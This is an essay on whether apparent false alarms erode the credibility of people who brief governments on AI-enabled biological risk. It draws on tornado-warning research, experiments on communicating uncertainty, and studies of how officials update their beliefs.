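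The arrangement brings the government closer to the companies that briefed it. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, quotes Matt Clifford praising its foresight. Clifford leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. His experience on both sides may help the project, and nothing suggests that he acted improperly. But a government that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for models, credits and technical support has more to lose by contradicting them. This makes the AI Security Institute's independence more important, because its staff may have to tell ministers that a partner's model is more or less dangerous than the company claims.

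## What research on false alarms says about lost credibility

No published study appears to have measured how much officials trust the people who brief them about AI risk, before or after the uplift trials. What officials have said and done in public since 2023 is a poor guide to that trust. A legislator can believe a briefer and still vote against a bill because it would hurt open-weight developers, or think the briefer is exaggerating and still vote for DNA screening because it is cheap.

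The most relevant surveys asked different questions or polled different people. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before the first controlled trials came out, and notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public or AI experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled American adults and found that one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Other respondents trusted university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists, among others.

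People can distrust AI scientists without doubting their warnings. University of Pennsylvania researchers surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was a fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences, so some people may distrust AI scientists because they believe AI is dangerous.

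Researchers have not asked officials, before and after a trial, how likely they think biological uplift is and how much they trust the people warning about it. Such a study would not be hard to run, and the Forecasting Research Institute did something similar with forecasters' risk estimates around the large wet-lab trial. For now, the best evidence comes from research on weather warnings, on how the public reacts to uncertainty, and on how aid officials read studies.

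### False alarms and early warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Every warning names a place and a time, as Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) explain in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, so anyone can check it once the time is up. By this standard, about 74% of American tornado warnings in the five years before their study were false alarms.

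A warning about a future capability can't be proven false before the period it covers. When RAND and OpenAI published their null results in January 2024, the period in Dario Amodei's forecast was still 18 months away, so it was too early to call his forecast a false alarm.

This protection ends on the date in the forecast. If a briefer then sets a later date, that is a new forecast, and the old one should still count as a failure. Otherwise a series of false alarms could be mistaken for a single early warning.

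The developers who switched on safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger were choosing how much evidence should trigger a precaution. Weather forecasters face the same choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, although their skill had not changed. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover. A developer that acts on weak evidence accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. If Anthropic had later found that Claude Opus 4 was safely below its threshold, the false alarm would have been a foreseeable result of the company's policy, not a failed prediction.

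Weather forecasters also have an advantage over people who brief governments on biological threats, because taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado and people can still see whether the forecast was right. If safeguards or DNA screening stop an attack, nobody may ever learn that the warning was right.

People mean different things by "false alarm." When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, with explanations ranging from honest mistakes to lies. The researchers feared that the second view could lead people to distrust future warnings.

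Likewise, in the dispute over AI, an official who thinks a briefer made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong may listen again, but one who suspects a lie probably will not. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, he was inviting people to suspect it of lying, and his accusation did not depend on a failed forecast.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

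LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran the clearest experiment on false alarms and credibility, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using an overnight temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. Salting cost money, and so did leaving the roads unsalted on a night when they froze.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a copy of the press release, describes an experiment with 354 participants. One version of the aid recommended salt 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). The 11 extra warnings therefore caught two more freezes but also produced nine more false alarms. People who received the more cautious advice trusted it less, followed it less often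 and made worse decisions. The researchers called the effect moderate.

Evidence from real storms is less consistent. Most of the older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that Trainor and colleagues reviewed found that false alarms made little or no difference to how people responded. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, using records that began in 1986. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that a tornado was more likely to kill people where false alarms were more common than average. According to Trainor and colleagues, an earlier analysis by the same economists found that high false alarm rates made deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely.

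Because casualty records cannot show whether victims had heard a warning and ignored it, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. They interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, and compared the answers with each county's official record of false alarms. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The published estimates convert to about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing, when the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher.

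Their other results do not fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers notice the false alarms, stop believing the boy and then ignore him. In most of the areas studied, more than half of the warnings had been false, yet 65% of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than others. Trust in local forecasters had no statistically significant link with action either.

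In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, false alarms reduced both trust in warnings and compliance with them. Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act on warnings, but found no sign that they had noticed the false alarms. The experiment is better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled the warnings. The interviews are closer to real life, but only 11% of the sampled households took part, and counties with many false alarms may differ from others in other ways. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their results. False alarms seem likely to have a modest effect on how people respond where warnings are frequent, but the reason is unclear.

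We can infer little from the size of this effect about briefings on biological weapons. An Oklahoma resident may hear many tornado warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right, while an official may hear a handful of briefings over several years about an event that has never happened. We therefore can't calculate a false-alarm rate for the briefings, and one failed forecast could damage credibility more or less than one unnecessary siren.

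An apparent false alarm could damage the credibility of those who brief governments on AI more than that of tornado forecasters, because the briefers have opponents. Opponents of AI regulation publicised the null results of 2024 and drew conclusions from them that the trials did not support, whereas nobody campaigns to persuade residents that a false tornado warning was a fraud. The damage could also be smaller, because a briefer can go back to the same official and explain what went wrong. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

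One finding about rare events probably does apply to officials. In his dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) explains that people tend to give a small probability too much weight when someone describes it to them once. The same risk seems less likely when they learn about it from experience, perhaps especially after repeated false alarms. An official who has just seen Casagrande's test tubes has had the risk described to them, but after several years without an attack, the same official is closer to judging it from experience. Their concern could fade without any new evidence or any mistake by the briefer, and an observer could easily misread this as lost credibility.

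### Admitting uncertainty

LeClerc and Joslyn found that when they added the probability of freezing to the forecast, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This helped more than lowering the rate of false alarms. It suggests that a briefer who worries about raising false alarms may gain more by stating the odds than by warning less often.

Briefers may worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this worry in five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. According to a summary of the same title by the research group AI Impacts, when communicators expressed uncertainty in numbers, people became less confident in the figure but did not lose trust in its source, which is the result a briefer would want. Kerr, van der Bles and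 colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, describe a growing body of research with similar findings.

People who brief officials on AI have seldom given them numbers that precise. Amodei told senators in 2023 that there was "a substantial risk", which could mean 10% or 60%. The finding about numbers does not show that vague phrases like this are equally safe for a speaker's reputation. By contrast, Hong and colleagues gave a range for how much chatbots helped novices in the laboratory. An official who hears the whole range knows that both no effect and a doubling are still possible, and has less reason to feel misled if the next trial comes out differently.

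Forecasts are harder to express this way than measurements. A probability of frost comes from models that meteorologists have checked against many past nights. Nobody has a comparable record for AI and biological weapons, so a briefer who says "30% by 2028" is giving a personal judgment, and the number may make it sound more scientific than it is. The number is still better than "soon" because officials can compare it with other people's numbers and later with events, but the briefer should also explain where it came from.

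These experiments tested members of the public, who had no particular stake in the answer, but an official's opponents may quote only whichever end of a range suits them. A briefer cannot prevent this, but stating the full range at the start makes it easier to show that they quoted selectively.

### How officials read studies

The closest evidence about officials comes from foreign aid. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment with 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each person estimated how much a programme such as cash transfers would raise school enrolment, and said how sure they were. They then saw results randomly set above or below their estimate, and estimated again.

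Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved towards the new result, on a scale where 0 means not moving and 1 means adopting the result completely. When the programme did better than people had expected, they moved about 0.17 further than when it did worse. In a stricter analysis, which left out people whose answers fell outside that range, the difference was about 0.08 and was not statistically significant.

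The implications for uplift trials are unclear. In the aid experiment, a large effect was also good news, so the researchers could not tell whether people were drawn to big numbers or to good news. In a trial of chatbots and biology, a large effect is bad news. Officials will give too much weight to null results if they favour good news, or to headlines about fourfold gains if they favour big numbers. A legislator's idea of good news may also depend on whether they are sponsoring a bill or opposing one.

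The second bias Vivalt and Coville studied is easier to apply. People paid too little attention to how precise a result was, though the evidence for this was noisier and often not statistically significant. Suppose an official expects chatbots to raise novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, give or take 10, and a trial then finds no difference. If the trial is precise to within about 5 points, the official should lower the estimate to about 4. If it is precise only to within 20, the official should lower it only to about 16. An official who ignores precision might settle on 10 in both cases, and so overreact to the less precise trial and underreact to the more precise one.

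This is how people can mistake a small study that "found no significant effect" for proof that there is none. The bias also makes people overconfident. In a simulation with six new studies, Vivalt and Coville estimated that a typical participant's range of likely effects would be 31% narrower than the evidence justified. They found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, so involving a scientist may not be enough to correct them. Policymakers did start out more confident than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

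Nakajima (2021) asked American state and local education officials to choose between studies and found that they preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. They had no preference for experiments over observational studies. If security officials are similar, they may not have discounted the MIT classroom exercise for lacking a comparison group that used only the internet.

Officials can still value evidence and respond to it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. Vivalt and Coville's participants also responded sensibly to uncertainty when dividing money: those who saw less precise results gave about 8 percentage points less to cash transfers and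 about 6 points more to further research. The US Commerce Department made a similar choice about open-weight models in 2024.

The way a result is presented can help people judge its precision. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people judged a study's value better from its sample size than from an equivalent confidence interval. Participants offered more money for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information. A briefer describing the wet-lab trial would therefore do well to start with the raw counts, four successes against five, because most listeners can see how little that difference means.

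These findings probably apply to AI briefings better than the weather research does, because they concern officials and professionals reading unfamiliar studies without quick feedback. But an official who misjudges a biological threat may never find out, or find out only through a catastrophe, whereas an aid official who misjudges a school programme can see enrolment figures a few years later.

### When a forecaster deserves to lose credibility

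It is fair to trust forecasters less when they make a testable prediction with a date and it proves wrong. The virologists who greatly overestimated how many chatbot users would succeed in the wet-lab trial had made such a prediction. Officials should give less weight to virologists' estimates of what beginners can do in a laboratory, but not to their knowledge of viruses.

Judgments of experts' credibility should count failures to warn as well as false alarms, because counting only false alarms favors experts who never warn about anything. The National Weather Service tracks both the share of tornadoes that its forecasters warned about and the share of their warnings that were false. Most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey erred by failing to warn, since they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a difficult test.

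The penalty should depend on how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gave an event a 60% chance has not made much of a mistake if it fails to happen once. When a catastrophe is rare, even a long wait without one reveals little about how likely it was. The same experts put the yearly chance of a very deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3% without certain advances in AI and 1.5%, five times as high, with them. If the true figure were 0.3%, there would be a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

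Officials who want to know whom to believe will have to judge briefers on their predictions of smaller, earlier events. For example, a briefer might predict that in a trial of 2027 models without safeguards, at least 20% of novices with chatbots will complete a set of laboratory tasks, and that this will be at least twice the share of novices who succeed with the internet alone. The briefer should also state how confident they are and what result would change their mind. A sceptic who thinks novices will fail for lack of practical skill can predict a percentage for the same trial.
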